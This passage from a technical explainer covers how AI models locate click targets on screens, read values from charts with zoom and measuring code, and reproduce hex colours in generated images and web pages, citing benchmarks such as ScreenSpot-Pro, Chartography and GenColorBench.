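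Normalised coordinates avoid much of this, because a target halfway across the image is still halfway across after resizing. The first version of Amazon's Nova models also resizes images automatically, and it uses normalised coordinates, according to AWS's *Image understanding*.

### Finding out why a click missed

Anthropic's May 2026 guide lists common failures and their likely causes. It draws on internal tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and the Claude 4.6 family, but gives no accuracy figures for clicking.

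| What happens | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks are always off in the same direction | The software gave the wrong image size, or the service shrank the image | Shrink the screenshot before sending it and give its exact size |
| Clicks land close to the target but miss | The target is tiny, the image lost detail when it shrank, or its proportions changed | Capture a smaller part of the screen, let the model zoom in, and keep the proportions |
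| The model clicks on something else entirely | The instruction is ambiguous, or similar elements are nearby | Describe the target's colour and position, or split the task into smaller steps |
| Accuracy is poor everywhere | The image exceeds the limits, or its resolution is too low | Start with 1,280 by 720 pixels |

According to Anthropic, shrinking screenshots correctly before sending them improves accuracy more than almost any other change. But correct conversion mainly fixes the first problem in the table.

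Clicks were also more accurate when the instruction came before the screenshot in the prompt. This is probably because language models usually process their input in order, so the name of the target can affect how the model processes the image only if it comes first.

Two popular methods gave no consistent improvement: cutting the screenshot into tiles sent separately, and drawing a coordinate grid over it for the model to measure from. The choice of resizing algorithm made no difference. Anthropic warns that results may vary, and doesn't specify in the guide whether the tiles came from the full-resolution screenshot. If they came from an image that was already small, they contained no extra detail and were unlikely to help.

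More reasoning didn't reliably help either. Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Opus 4.6, although Opus was better at reasoning. With the 4.6 models, the highest reasoning setting was no more accurate on computer tasks than the one below it. Anthropic says this is because these tasks depend mostly on perception. These findings may not hold for newer models, since Opus 4.7 clicked about as precisely as Sonnet 4.6 and scored best on computer tasks at its highest reasoning setting.

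Some failures that look like bad clicks happen because the target is missing from the screenshot. The operating system draws certain drop-down menus outside the web page, so a screenshot of the page doesn't show them, and the model can't click on them accurately.

### Choosing an element instead of a position

On a web page, a language model can avoid coordinates by using the accessibility tree, the browser's structured description of the page's links, buttons and fields. Screen readers for blind people use the same tree.

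With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the model requests a description of the page, and the developer's software returns a list in which every element has a label, such as a "Search" button labelled ref_4. To press the button, the model requests a click on ref_4, and the software finds that element and clicks it. The model never writes a coordinate, so it can't get one slightly wrong. It can also set the value of a form field directly. To tick the checkbox from the earlier example, it would request the value "true" for that element, and the size of the checkbox on the screen would not matter.

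This method also works better when the page layout shifts. If a banner loads after the screenshot and pushes the page down by 60 pixels, a click at the old coordinates may land on a different button without any warning, while a label still leads to the right one. If the page changes so much that a label is no longer valid, the software can return an error, and the model reads the page again. Playwright, a widely used program for controlling browsers, returns such an error with advice to capture the page again.

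The labels are reliable only if the model's list matches the software's current numbering. If the software renumbers the elements while the model still has the old list, ref_4 may now belong to a different button, and the model will click that button without getting an error.

Both toolmakers recommend labels where the page provides them, based on experience rather than measured comparisons. Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse* calls labels more reliable than coordinates for most web applications, and Anthropic adds that reading the list often takes fewer tokens than a screenshot.

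Many things on a screen have no useful entry in the tree. Maps and drawing programs often paint their contents onto a single surface, which the tree lists as one element at most. Videos and remote desktops have the same problem. Dragging an object also requires coordinates in Anthropic's tool. Outside the browser, desktop programs often don't expose their structure, and some older ones have none, as Wang and colleagues point out in their 2025 work on screen coordinates.

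The model can also use the keyboard, which works in desktop programs too. Anthropic recommends shortcuts or the Tab key for very small targets, such as checkboxes and the icons in the corner of the desktop. Pressing Tab moves from one element to the next, so the model might request four presses to reach a checkbox and then the space bar to tick it. The model then has to supply a small whole number instead of a precise position. If that number is wrong, it selects the wrong element, but it can check a screenshot before pressing the space bar.

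### Models that point at the image

When the model can't use labels or the keyboard, it has to find the target in the screenshot. Two research groups changed how models do this and tested the results on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of 1,581 tasks from 23 professional desktop programs, including Photoshop, Premiere and Visual Studio Code, according to the *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard*. Each task consists of a high-resolution screenshot and an instruction, and an answer is correct if the point lies inside the target.

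*GUI-Actor* (2025), from Microsoft and two universities, presents a model that doesn't write coordinates at all. It works in four steps:

1. Where the digits would normally go, the model writes a special token that means "here".
2. An added component compares the internal vector of this token with the vector of every visual token and gives each block of the image a score.
3. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The blocks with the largest shares are the candidates for the click.
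4. Optionally, a second, smaller model checks the candidates. It receives the screenshot with a red circle at the proposed place and judges whether the place fits the instruction. The software accepts the first candidate that passes.

The training differs as well. A model that learns to write coordinates usually has one correct answer per example, such as (523, 217), although (530, 220) might press the same button. GUI-Actor's training treats every block that the button touches as correct. Its added loss is:

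loss = Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the share of attention the model gives to block i, and pᵢ is the share it should give. If a button touches four blocks, each should get 1/4. The loss is 0 when the model divides all its attention equally among them. If it puts half its attention elsewhere and divides the rest equally among the four, each gets 1/8, and the loss is 4 × 1/4 × ln 2 = 0.69.

The researchers compared GUI-Actor with a model trained from the same Qwen2-VL-7B on the same data, but which wrote its coordinates as text. GUI-Actor got 40.7% of the ScreenSpot-Pro tasks right, and the other model got 15.6%. On the original ScreenSpot, an easier test with ordinary phone, desktop and web screens, the scores were much closer, at 88.3% and 85.1%. Pointing at blocks therefore helped mainly on large, crowded screens unlike those in the training data.

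Some of the 25-point gap on ScreenSpot-Pro may come from the limited training. UI-TARS-7B, which also writes coordinates but was trained for longer and on much more data, reached 35.7%. Adding the second model as a checker raised GUI-Actor's score to 44.2%, and a version based on the newer Qwen2.5-VL reached 47.7%.

One GUI-Actor experiment helps show whether models fail to see a target or fail to report its position. It left Qwen2-VL-7B unchanged and trained only the added parts, about 103 million parameters. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 1.6% to 22.9%, and to 35.8% with the checker. Since the original model's parameters didn't change, it must already have represented much of what was on the screen but been unable to turn this into correct coordinates. Seeing small pictures was still a problem. The fully trained GUI-Actor found only 16.4% of icons, compared with 55.8% of targets that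 contained text.

GUI-Actor's output is as coarse as the grid of visual tokens, so its scores don't distinguish between two points in the same block. This doesn't matter for a button several blocks wide, but it makes the method less suited to tasks such as setting a slider to an exact value.

Wang and colleagues kept the written coordinates and placed extra tokens before the image as a ruler, showing which pixel numbers go with which blocks. Each token contains a pixel number as text and shares its position code with the block that starts at that pixel. The model can find the token that matches the target's position, copy its number and add the remaining distance.

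With blocks of 28 pixels and a marker at every eighth block, the markers are 0, 224, 448, 672 and so on. For the point (523, 217), the model would calculate:

- x = 448 + 75 = 523
- y = 0 + 217 = 217

The number to be added is always less than 224, whatever the screen size. The same markers serve both directions, so the ruler usually adds less than 1% to the number of visual tokens.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without the ruler on the same screenshots of websites. Its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was 34.6% without the ruler and 37.2% with it, a modest improvement. The paper's introduction gives a larger increase, from 31.1%, but its results table lists that score for a different model, UGround-V1-7B.

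The researchers also trained a model from a more basic starting point, adding one change at a time. Giving each block separate row and column positions instead of a single running number raised accuracy from 26.8% to 29.2%. Encoding the two directions more evenly added 0.2 percentage points, and the ruler added another 2.7.

The ruler resembles the coordinate grid that didn't help in Anthropic's tests, but the ruler's numbers are text tokens, which the model doesn't have to read from the image, and the model trained with them. A model given a screenshot with a grid drawn on it may never have learned to use one.

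### Current scores

Leading models now do far better on ScreenSpot-Pro than either of these small research models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, at first to a limited group of business customers (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7% without tools, and also lists scores for two other recent models. The table compares these scores with earlier results.

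| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | *GUI-Actor* |
| Claude, early computer-use version | 17.1% | *GUI-Actor* |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ruler | 37.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| GUI-Actor-7B with checker | 47.7% | *GUI-Actor* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | OpenAI |

GPT-6 Astra's ScreenSpot-Pro result shows that a general model can now find most small targets on professional screens without zooming in. OpenAI's table doesn't explain how the model represents positions, so we can't tell from this result whether writing digits or pointing at blocks is the better design. The table also has no ScreenSpot-Pro scores for Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

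A model with 92.7% accuracy still misses about one target in fourteen. At that rate, without checking its work, it would get ten clicks in a row right less than half the time (0.927¹⁰ ≈ 0.47). Most real targets are easier than those in ScreenSpot-Pro, and a model can look at a new screenshot and try again.

Checking matters because a missed click usually produces no error message. Claude can request several actions at once, such as clicking a search box and then typing. If the click lands beside the box, the software still reports that it clicked, and the text goes into whatever field was active before. Anthropic suggests telling the model to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the result before continuing. It still advises against using Claude without human oversight for tasks that require perfect precision.

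## Reading values from a chart with a zoom tool

An error of a few pixels can change the answer read from a chart, whereas a click that is a few pixels off usually still lands on the button. Yasser and Abrams (2025), in *Giving Claude a zoom tool for reading fine image detail*, drew a line chart of the monthly output of six products and asked whether Widget-A or Widget-E was higher in month 48. Widget-E was higher by about 26 units, which put the two lines roughly 8 pixels apart just before they crossed.

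Without the zoom tool, Claude Fable 5 wrongly chose Widget-A in 36 of 40 attempts. When it could request enlarged parts of the chart, it correctly chose Widget-E in all 40. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so without the tool the model was consistently misreading the chart. In one reply it placed the crossing at about month 47, before the month in question instead of after it.

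### Why enlarging helps

Some detail in a large chart never reaches the model because the image is shrunk first. According to Anthropic, recent Claude models receive a chart of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels at 2,576 by 1,449. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, so two thin lines with a narrow gap between them can become one thicker line. A chart that originally had one thicker line could produce the same small image, and no prompt could then help the model tell the two charts apart.

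The widget chart had a different problem. It measured only 1,325 by 777 pixels, so the service passed it to the model without shrinking it, but the gap between the lines was less than a third of the height of one 28-pixel block. Fine detail inside a block is hard for a model to use, especially on a crowded chart, but it isn't always lost. Yasser and Abrams conclude that a model can't resolve such a gap at all, which seems too strong, because Shi and colleagues found that recent models could locate a single dot to within about a pixel.

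The zoom tool helps with both problems. It works as follows:

1. The developer's software resizes the chart to the size the model will receive, sends that copy and keeps the original.
2. The model requests a region by giving the pixel coordinates of two opposite corners.
3. The software finds the same region in the original and cuts it out.
4. It enlarges this crop to the largest size the model accepts and returns it.
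5. The model answers the question or requests another region.

On the widget chart, Fable 5 first requested a region of 140 by 130 pixels around the crossing, then one of 50 by 50 pixels. The software's resizing rule enlarges the second crop to 1,932 by 1,932 pixels. The 8-pixel gap becomes about 309 pixels, or eleven blocks, so the model can see which line is on top.

For a larger chart, the crop needs to come from the original, because enlarging the copy would only make the blended lines bigger. A region 300 pixels wide on the 2,576-pixel copy is 447 pixels wide on the 3,840-pixel original.

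### Results on 100 professional charts

Yasser and Abrams also tested the tool on Chartography, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI. Its 100 questions come from professionals who read specialised charts at work, such as survival curves, wind maps and stock price charts. Experts set the range of acceptable answers for each chart. For example, the 50th-percentile height of a four-year-old girl on one chart is 100.5 cm, and any answer from 100 to 101 cm counts as correct. Wind speed maps can't be read as precisely, so the accepted range on one may be 140 to 150 miles per hour.

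Surge AI built the benchmark because models had nearly solved the older ones. *ChartMuseum* (2025) has 1,162 questions about real charts. It also included an experiment with artificial charts, in which models got worse as the charts became more complex but people did not. By mid-2026, several models scored above 80% on its main questions. But high scores on familiar tests can be misleading. Mercor reports that four recent models scored 92% to 95% on CharXiv, a set of charts from scientific papers, but about 83% on the company's own extended version.

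In July 2026, Yasser and Abrams asked two models every Chartography question once with the zoom tool and once without it.

| Model | Accuracy without zoom | Accuracy with zoom | Cost per question without zoom | Cost per question with zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29% | 73% | $0.08 | $0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 44% | $0.02 | $0.64 |

Accuracy more than doubled for both models. With 100 questions, chance could move each score by up to about ten percentage points, which is far less than the improvement. The cost rose 12-fold for Fable 5 and 32-fold for Sonnet 5, because each zoom adds another image and sends the conversation to the model again.

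### The errors that remained

Fable 5 still got 27 questions wrong with the zoom tool, and Sonnet 5 got 56 wrong. Yasser and Abrams don't break these errors down by cause. On their widget chart, Sonnet 5 answered correctly in only one of ten attempts with the same tool, which shows that seeing the detail is sometimes not enough.

Surge AI describes the mistakes that models made on the benchmark without tools, and zooming would probably help with only some of them. Models often followed the right curve but read its value from the wrong gridline or confused two neighbouring axis labels. A closer view makes both mistakes less likely.

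In other cases the model must first find the part of the chart to enlarge. One question used a Sankey diagram, which shows flows as bands of different widths. Every model found the largest flow into one sector but missed three thinner ones beside it. A model that misses the thin bands is unlikely to enlarge that part of the diagram.

Enlarging a chart can't supply missing professional knowledge either. In one engineering question, models had to find the size of a riprap apron, a bed of stones that protects the ground where water leaves a pipe. The flow was below the range plotted for that pipe. Engineers use the lowest plotted value in this situation, but none of the models did, and most extended the curve beyond the chart instead.

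### Measuring the image with code

Zooming lets a model see more detail, but the model still estimates the value by eye. In the recorded run with the tool, Fable 5 put Widget-E at about 5,310 units and Widget-A at about 5,290. It had the order right, but its estimates differed by 20 units, while the actual difference was 26.

A program can measure the chart instead. Suppose it needs the value of a bar on a chart whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 100:

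1. It finds the tick marks on the axis and matches them to their labels. The tick for 0 is at pixel row 400, and the tick for 100 is at row 100, since rows count from the top.
2. It moves down through the image above the bar until the colour changes. The top of the bar is at row 187.
3. The top is therefore 400 − 187 = 213 rows above zero, and 100 units take up 400 − 100 = 300 rows.
4. The value is 213 / 300 × 100 = 71.

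For any axis with evenly spaced values, the formula is:

value = lower label + (lower row − mark's row) / (lower row − upper row) × (upper label − lower label)

An error of one row changes the result by a third of a unit, so row 186 would give 71.33 and row 188 would give 70.67. Shrinking the chart to half its height would make each row cover two-thirds of a unit, so the program should measure the original image.

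Enlarging a crop doesn't make this measurement more precise, because software calculates the added pixels from the existing ones. Enlargement helps a model, which takes in an image as blocks, but a program can already read every pixel. On the widget chart, 26 units took up about 8 pixels, so each pixel covered a little over 3 units. A program that located both lines to within a pixel would get their order right without enlargement.

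The model often supplies some of the positions, and the code only does the calculation. If the model places the top of the bar at row 190 instead of 187, the code returns 70 instead of 71.

### Models that write their own image code

Many models can now write such programs while they answer. Google added this ability to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 (Doshi, 2026, *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*). The model writes Python code that crops, rotates or draws on an image, then receives the result as a new image. Google reports a gain of 5% to 10% on most of its vision tests. Letting the model inspect roof edges and other details this way also improved accuracy by 5% at a company that checks building plans.

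In one of Google's examples, the model counts the fingers on a hand by drawing a numbered box around each one. The numbers keep it from losing count, but the model still decides where the boxes go. If it overlooks a finger, the count will be wrong even though the drawing looks neat. At launch, Gemini 3 Flash zoomed in on small details without a specific instruction, but it needed one to rotate an image or calculate from what it saw.

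Reading a gauge is like reading a chart, because the value depends on where the needle lies between two marks. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model for robots. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* reports that it read 86% of instruments correctly by itself and 93% when it could also zoom in and use code to work out the needle's position. The previous version read 23% correctly, so most of the progress came from the model rather than the code. Google's guide *Agentic vision* shows how to have Gemini Robotics ER 2, which has since replaced version 1.6, use code to read a gauge or measure the liquid in a container, but gives no accuracy figures.

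Anthropic has tested Claude on Chartography with a cropping tool and an environment for running code. The table combines results that Anthropic published in July and September 2026. Each score is an average of five runs at the highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Without tools | With code and cropping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.0% | 85.2% |
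| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |

Fable 5 gained 48 points in Anthropic's test, compared with 44 from the zoom tool alone in the test by Yasser and Abrams. The tests used different settings, and Fable 5's score without tools was higher in Anthropic's, so the comparison doesn't show how much measuring with code adds to zooming. Yasser and Abrams note that a model that can run code will typically write its own program to crop and enlarge images, so some of the gain in the table may also come from zooming.

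Anthropic also found that Opus 5 scored much higher, at the same or lower cost, with both tools and reasoning than with extra reasoning alone. Surge AI's observations suggest that this is because the model often starts a long chain of reasoning from a misread value and never corrects it, while a new crop gives it something else to check.

The benefit depends on the material. On GDP.pdf, a Surge AI test of questions about long professional documents, Fable 5.1 scored 85.1% with the same tools and 85.4% without them.

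The newest models read charts better without tools. When Surge AI introduced Chartography, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score without tools, at 45%. Surge AI's *Chartography* leaderboard now lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71% and Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, also without tools. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 73.4% for the new Claude model and 72.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

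Fable 5.2 does as well without tools as Fable 5 did with the zoom tool, although both models have the same limits on image size. Many of Fable 5's errors must therefore have come from how it interpreted the image it received, rather than from detail lost when the image was shrunk. Fable 5.2 still scores about 13 points lower without tools than Fable 5.1 did with code and cropping.

### Where measuring code goes wrong

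If the program matches a tick to the wrong label, every value it calculates will be wrong. Suppose the axis in the earlier example has a label every 20 units, so that the tick for 80 is at row 160. A program that reads this tick as 100 will calculate 213 / 240 × 100 = 88.75 for the bar instead of 71. Checking a third tick would reveal the mistake, because the same calculation would give 50 for the tick at row 280, which is labelled 40.

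Logarithmic axes need a different formula, because equal distances on them stand for equal ratios. If 1 is at row 400 and 100 is at row 100, the value 10 lies halfway between them, at row 250. For a mark at row 187:

- log₁₀(value) = 213 / 300 × 2 = 1.42
- value = 10^1.42 = 26.3

The formula for an ordinary axis would give 71.3, almost three times the correct value. Checking a third tick would reveal the mistake here too, because that formula would give 50.5 for the tick labelled 10. An error of one row changes any value on this axis by about 1.5%, so the absolute error is larger near the top than near the bottom.

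Overlapping marks are harder to read. A program can follow a line by its colour, but where two lines cross, one covers the other, and the program may continue along the wrong one. *chart parse bench*, a set of charts for testing data-extraction software, includes a chart with eight lines designed to cause this mistake. Another has two nearly parallel lines less than one line width apart. No measurement can recover a part of a line that another line hides completely, so the program has to infer it from the visible parts.

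Image compression can also shift a measurement. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, which can blur a sharp edge over several rows. The program then has to pick one of those rows as the top of the bar, and in the example above, three rows make a difference of one unit. Many programs also halve the colour detail when they save a JPEG. Yasser and Abrams turn this setting off for their enlarged crops because it can smear coloured lines that are only one or two pixels wide. They still use JPEG because several large crops in a lossless format could exceed Anthropic's limit of 32 megabytes per request. Code that runs on the developer's computer can avoid this extra loss by measuring the original file, but it can't recover detail that was already lost if that file is itself a heavily compressed JPEG.

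## Producing a specified colour

A hex code specifies a colour exactly, and a language model can easily copy one from a brand guide. Given that code, a web browser fills an area with the exact colour, but an image generator often produces a different one.

### Hex codes in image prompts

*GenColorBench* (Butt, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open image generators on 44,464 prompts covering more than 400 colours and 108 kinds of object. The colours came from the ISCC-NBS system, an American standard for naming colours, and from the names that web designers use, such as "crimson". About 11,500 of the prompts gave the colour as a hex code or three RGB values instead of a name. Each model made four images per prompt. The table shows how often the object had the right colour.

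| Model | Colour names | Hex and RGB values |
|---|---|---|
| Sana | 49.85% | 15.80% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 49.83% | 9.41% |
| PixArt-α | 49.61% | 6.36% |
| PixArt-Σ | 47.36% | 6.47% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 45.97% | 7.45% |
| OmniGen2 | 42.47% | 17.49% |
| BLIP3o | 40.59% | 28.31% |
| FLUX.1 | 33.70% | 9.14% |
| Janus Pro | 29.55% | 3.66% |

The best models were right only about half the time when given colour names, and every model did worse when given numbers. BLIP3o was clearly the best with numbers but came seventh with names.

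The models also had more trouble with objects that have a usual colour, such as fruit and animals, than with cars or clothes. When a prompt gave different colours to several objects, no model got more than 12% right.

### Measuring the colour of a shaded object

Scoring these images is harder than comparing two codes, because a shaded object has no single exact colour. Suppose a mug is #1E90FF, the bright blue from the first section, in full light. Where half as much light reaches it, its pixels are #1368BC. A highlight is paler, and a red tablecloth may add a reddish tint near the base. People mostly ignore this variation and see one blue mug, but the image contains hundreds of different codes.

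The variation is easier to handle in CIELAB, which describes a colour by its lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and its positions on green-to-red and blue-to-yellow axes. The mug is about (59, 10, −63) in full light and (44, 8, −50) in half light. These colours are about 20 units apart, which is easily noticeable. But the ratio of 10 to −63 is nearly the same as that of 8 to −50, so on a chart of the two colour axes both points lie on nearly the same line through the centre. The line's direction gives the hue, and shading mostly moves a colour along the line.

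The measurement in GenColorBench makes use of this:

1. A small vision-language model checks that the image contains the requested object.
2. Other software outlines the object and leaves out parts that should have a different colour, such as a car's windows and tyres.
3. The program converts the remaining pixels to CIELAB and finds the line along which their two colour values vary most. The average lightness and the average position along this line give the dominant colour.
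4. It compares the dominant colour with the requested one and with that colour's nearest neighbours in the same list of names. The image passes if the differences in hue, in colour strength and in overall appearance are all below a threshold, typically 5.

The last step is lenient. In CIELAB, people can't see a difference of less than about 1, and designers usually accept one below 5. The program also accepts neighbouring colours, so an image can pass without closely matching the requested code. The low scores for hex and RGB prompts therefore don't result from an overly strict test.

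### Vision-language models as judges

Many tests of image generators use a vision-language model to judge the colours instead. To test this method, Butt and colleagues made 2,464 computer-generated images of single objects in known colours and showed them to seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters.

The models' best result was 49.01%, which Qwen2-VL-7B achieved on yes-or-no questions about 29 broad colours. If half the correct answers were yes, random guessing would score about 50%. With the finer set of web colours, the best model chose the right RGB values from a list 24.73% of the time and named the colour or its code without a list 12.17% of the time. The measurement program identified 96.46% of the broad colours and 92.00% of the web colours.

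These judges are small and now old, so the result may not apply to current frontier models. The program also had an easy task, since every image showed one object with a known outline. In a crowded picture, it could measure the colour of the wrong object. But the comparison still shows that a model's approval is weak evidence that an image has the right colour, especially when ordinary software can measure the pixels.

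### Why generators misread the codes

One likely cause is a lack of examples. Image generators learn from pictures with captions. Butt and colleagues counted colour terms in the captions of LAION-2B, a large public collection of web images, and found that numeric colours such as #000080 were much rarer than names such as "navy blue". Even when a caption contains a code, the object in the photograph usually has shadows and highlights, so few of its pixels match the code.

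Another cause may be the way generators split colour codes into tokens. Butt, Hernández and colleagues (2026) report in *NumColor* that older generators split #FF5733 into #, FF, 57 and 33, none of which means orange by itself. They found that each piece directed the generator's attention to a different part of the picture, often away from the object it should have coloured. Stable Diffusion 3 painted the object yellow when prompted for #1D0AE7, a strong blue.

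Their method, also called NumColor, replaces the pieces with a single vector for the whole colour. Storing a vector for each of the 16.7 million codes would be impractical, so the method learns 6,707 of them, spaced 5 units apart in CIELAB, and mixes the eight nearest. The weight of each falls with its distance d from the requested colour:

weight = e^(−d/2) / sum of e^(−d/2) over the eight

If the mix contained only two vectors, at distances of 1 and 3, their weights would be 73% and 27%. FLUX.1's score on hex and RGB prompts rose from 9.1% to 51.9%, although the researchers didn't change the part of the model that generates images.

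A second experiment suggests that the splitting matters less in newer generators. Some of them use a language model to read the prompt, and even the small Qwen3-4B can plausibly describe the colour of a code such as #F0FFF1. In *Paint-Anything*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) left this language model unchanged and trained only the part that draws. They put a tag on each side of every code, but the language model still received each code in pieces. FLUX.2-4B's score on the same test rose from 34.0% to 57.9%. The pieces must therefore have carried enough information about the colour, but the drawing part had not learned to use it.

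The captions had lacked colour codes, so for this experiment's training data the researchers measured the main colour of each object in real photographs, using CIELAB, and wrote its code into the caption. In a check of 100 labels, 96 matched the colour a person saw. Shadows make such labels approximate, so the researchers also added 10,000 images, each filled with a single solid colour and paired with its exact code.

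These solid images helped most when the researchers used them for only part of the training. A generator of this kind starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and the overall colour settles in the early, noisiest steps. Using solid images at every step made the model better at generating coloured objects but worse at recolouring existing ones, while using them only at the noisiest steps improved both.

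### Image generators in 2026

The 34.0% that FLUX.2-4B scored before any extra training is almost four times FLUX.1's score. Xie and colleagues also tested several generators on a new set of hex prompts with randomly chosen colours. Software outlined the object, averaged its pixels and calculated the error, which is the average difference between the measured and requested values of red, green and blue. The score is:

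score = 100 × (1 − (error − 16) / 48)

An error of 16 or less gets the full 100 points, and an error of 64 or more gets none. Under this rule, #2E80EF gets full points as a match for #1E90FF, because each of its three values is off by exactly 16.

| Model | Generating an object | Recolouring a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 23.0 | – |
| Qwen-Image | 25.2 | 54.4 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 33.6 | – |
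| FLUX.2-4B | 37.0 | 58.9 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 51.7 | 68.9 |
| FLUX.2-4B with hex training | 68.6 | 75.6 |

Training on the right examples helped more than model size. After training on hex codes, FLUX.2-4B overtook FLUX.2-dev, which has seven times as many parameters when the language model is included.

Even if a model gives every object the right surface colour, the scores can't all reach 100, because this test averages the pixels without correcting for shade. If half of the blue mug's surface were in half light, its average colour would be off by about 20 and it would score 92. If the whole mug were in half light, it would score 51. Shading can explain some of the missing points, but probably not why Qwen-Image scores half as much as FLUX.2-dev.

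FLUX.2-4B does much better when prompts give the same colours by name. On prompts that combine coloured objects, it averaged 0.72 out of 1 with names such as "tomato" and 0.38 with the corresponding codes, such as #FF6347. A language model that writes prompts for this generator could therefore replace a code with a name, but only a tiny fraction of codes have one. After the hex training, FLUX.2-4B averaged 0.79 with both names and codes.

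Most published hex scores are for open models. *Exploring the AI Obedience* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included three leading closed generators in a simpler test, which asked for an image filled with one plain colour. The paper's main test used colour names. The table gives two measures from that test, both scored from 0 to 1, with lower being better.

| Model | Distance from the target colour | Unevenness |
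|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.083 | 0.006 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.084 | 0.047 |
| FLUX.2 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.093 | 0.033 |
| Seedream 5 | 0.093 | 0.015 |

The closed models, GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5, produced more even colour than the open ones but came no closer to the target overall. The test can't show much more about their accuracy, because each colour name covers a range of shades and the answer key contains only one.

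In separate examples with hex codes, Li and colleagues found that Qwen-Image added gradients to images that should have been plain. Telling it not to paint ripples caused it to add them. When they asked for one colour on the left 31.5% of the image and another on the rest, it divided the image in half.

*GenOlympiad* (2026) tests newer closed generators, including GPT-Image-2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, on a wide range of difficult prompts, but does not score colour codes separately. GPT-Image-2.5 met all the requirements of a prompt 14.9% of the time by itself and 33.0% of the time when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first. Many of its failures therefore came from how it interpreted the request, which may also be true of its errors with colour codes.

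### Readable text on a web page

When a model writes the code for a web page, it can set a text colour with a line such as `color: #767676`, and the browser uses exactly that value. The model still has to choose a value that follows any brand rules and keeps the text readable.

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard for making web pages usable by people with disabilities, set a minimum contrast between text and background. The calculation has three steps. First, software divides each of the three RGB values by 255 and converts the result, c, into an amount of light:

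light = ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

For very dark values, with c up to about 0.04, the formula is c / 12.92 instead. The second step combines the three amounts into the luminance, a measure of brightness:

luminance = 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue

The third step compares the two colours:

contrast = (lighter luminance + 0.05) / (darker luminance + 0.05)

White has a luminance of 1 and black has a luminance of 0, so black on white has a contrast of 1.05 / 0.05 = 21. Green counts for almost ten times as much as blue in luminance. According to WebAIM's *Contrast and Color Accessibility*, pure blue text on white therefore has a contrast of 8.6, while pure green text has only 1.4 and is very hard to read.

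Ordinary text needs a contrast of at least 4.5. Two nearly identical greys on a white background fall on opposite sides of this limit:

- #767676 has the value 118 in all three channels. Its luminance is 0.1812, and its contrast is 1.05 / 0.2312 = 4.54, so it passes.
- #777777 has the value 119. Its luminance is 0.1845, and its contrast is 1.05 / 0.2345 = 4.48, so it fails.

WebAIM says that a contrast ratio of 4.48 may not be rounded up to 4.5. Nobody could see the difference between these two greys, and a language model that estimates contrast ratios could easily put either one on the wrong side of the 4.5 threshold, whereas a few lines of code calculate the ratio correctly every time.

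When the code shows that a colour fails, a designer has to decide what to change. White text on a #1E90FF button has a contrast of 3.24. That is enough for large text, which needs only 3, but not for an ordinary label. Black text on the same button passes, with a contrast of 6.49. Keeping the white text and darkening the button to #1777D5 also works, raising the contrast to 4.53. Black text changes the look of the button and the darker blue changes the brand colour, and the formula doesn't measure which matters more.

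Code can also find colours that people miss. If a link has no underline, its colour must have a contrast of at least 3 with the surrounding text as well as 4.5 with the background. WebAIM gives the example of dark grey text, #2E2E2E, on white. The blue #0079AD stands out enough from the background but not from the text, and the lighter #0081B8 has the opposite problem. WebAIM concludes that no link colour can meet both requirements here. But the formulas leave a very narrow gap:

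- The text has a luminance of 0.0273, so the link's luminance plus 0.05 must be at least 3 × 0.0773 = 0.2320.
- White has a luminance of 1, so the same sum must be at most 1.05 / 4.5 = 0.2333.

The blue #007DBC gives 0.2330. Its contrast is 4.51 with the background and 3.01 with the text, so it passes both tests.

Many existing pages don't meet the standard. *Colour Contrast on the Web* (Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez, 2026) examined archived homepages from the 500 sites that the web archive Common Crawl had visited most often. The 240 pages with usable colour settings contained 4,327 combinations of text and background colour. Of these, 40.9% had a contrast below 4.5, and only about a fifth of the sites had no failures.

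The true failure rate could be quite different. When the code set only a text colour, the researchers assumed a white background. White text intended for a dark photograph would then get a contrast of 1, the lowest possible. Seven of the ten sites at the bottom of their ranking have this value. The researchers also counted colour combinations that may never appear on the page, and large text, which needs a contrast of only 3.

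The audit doesn't distinguish pages that people wrote from pages that models wrote, so it can't show how often models choose failing colours. But language models learn to write web pages largely from existing ones, so their training data probably contains many poor colour combinations.

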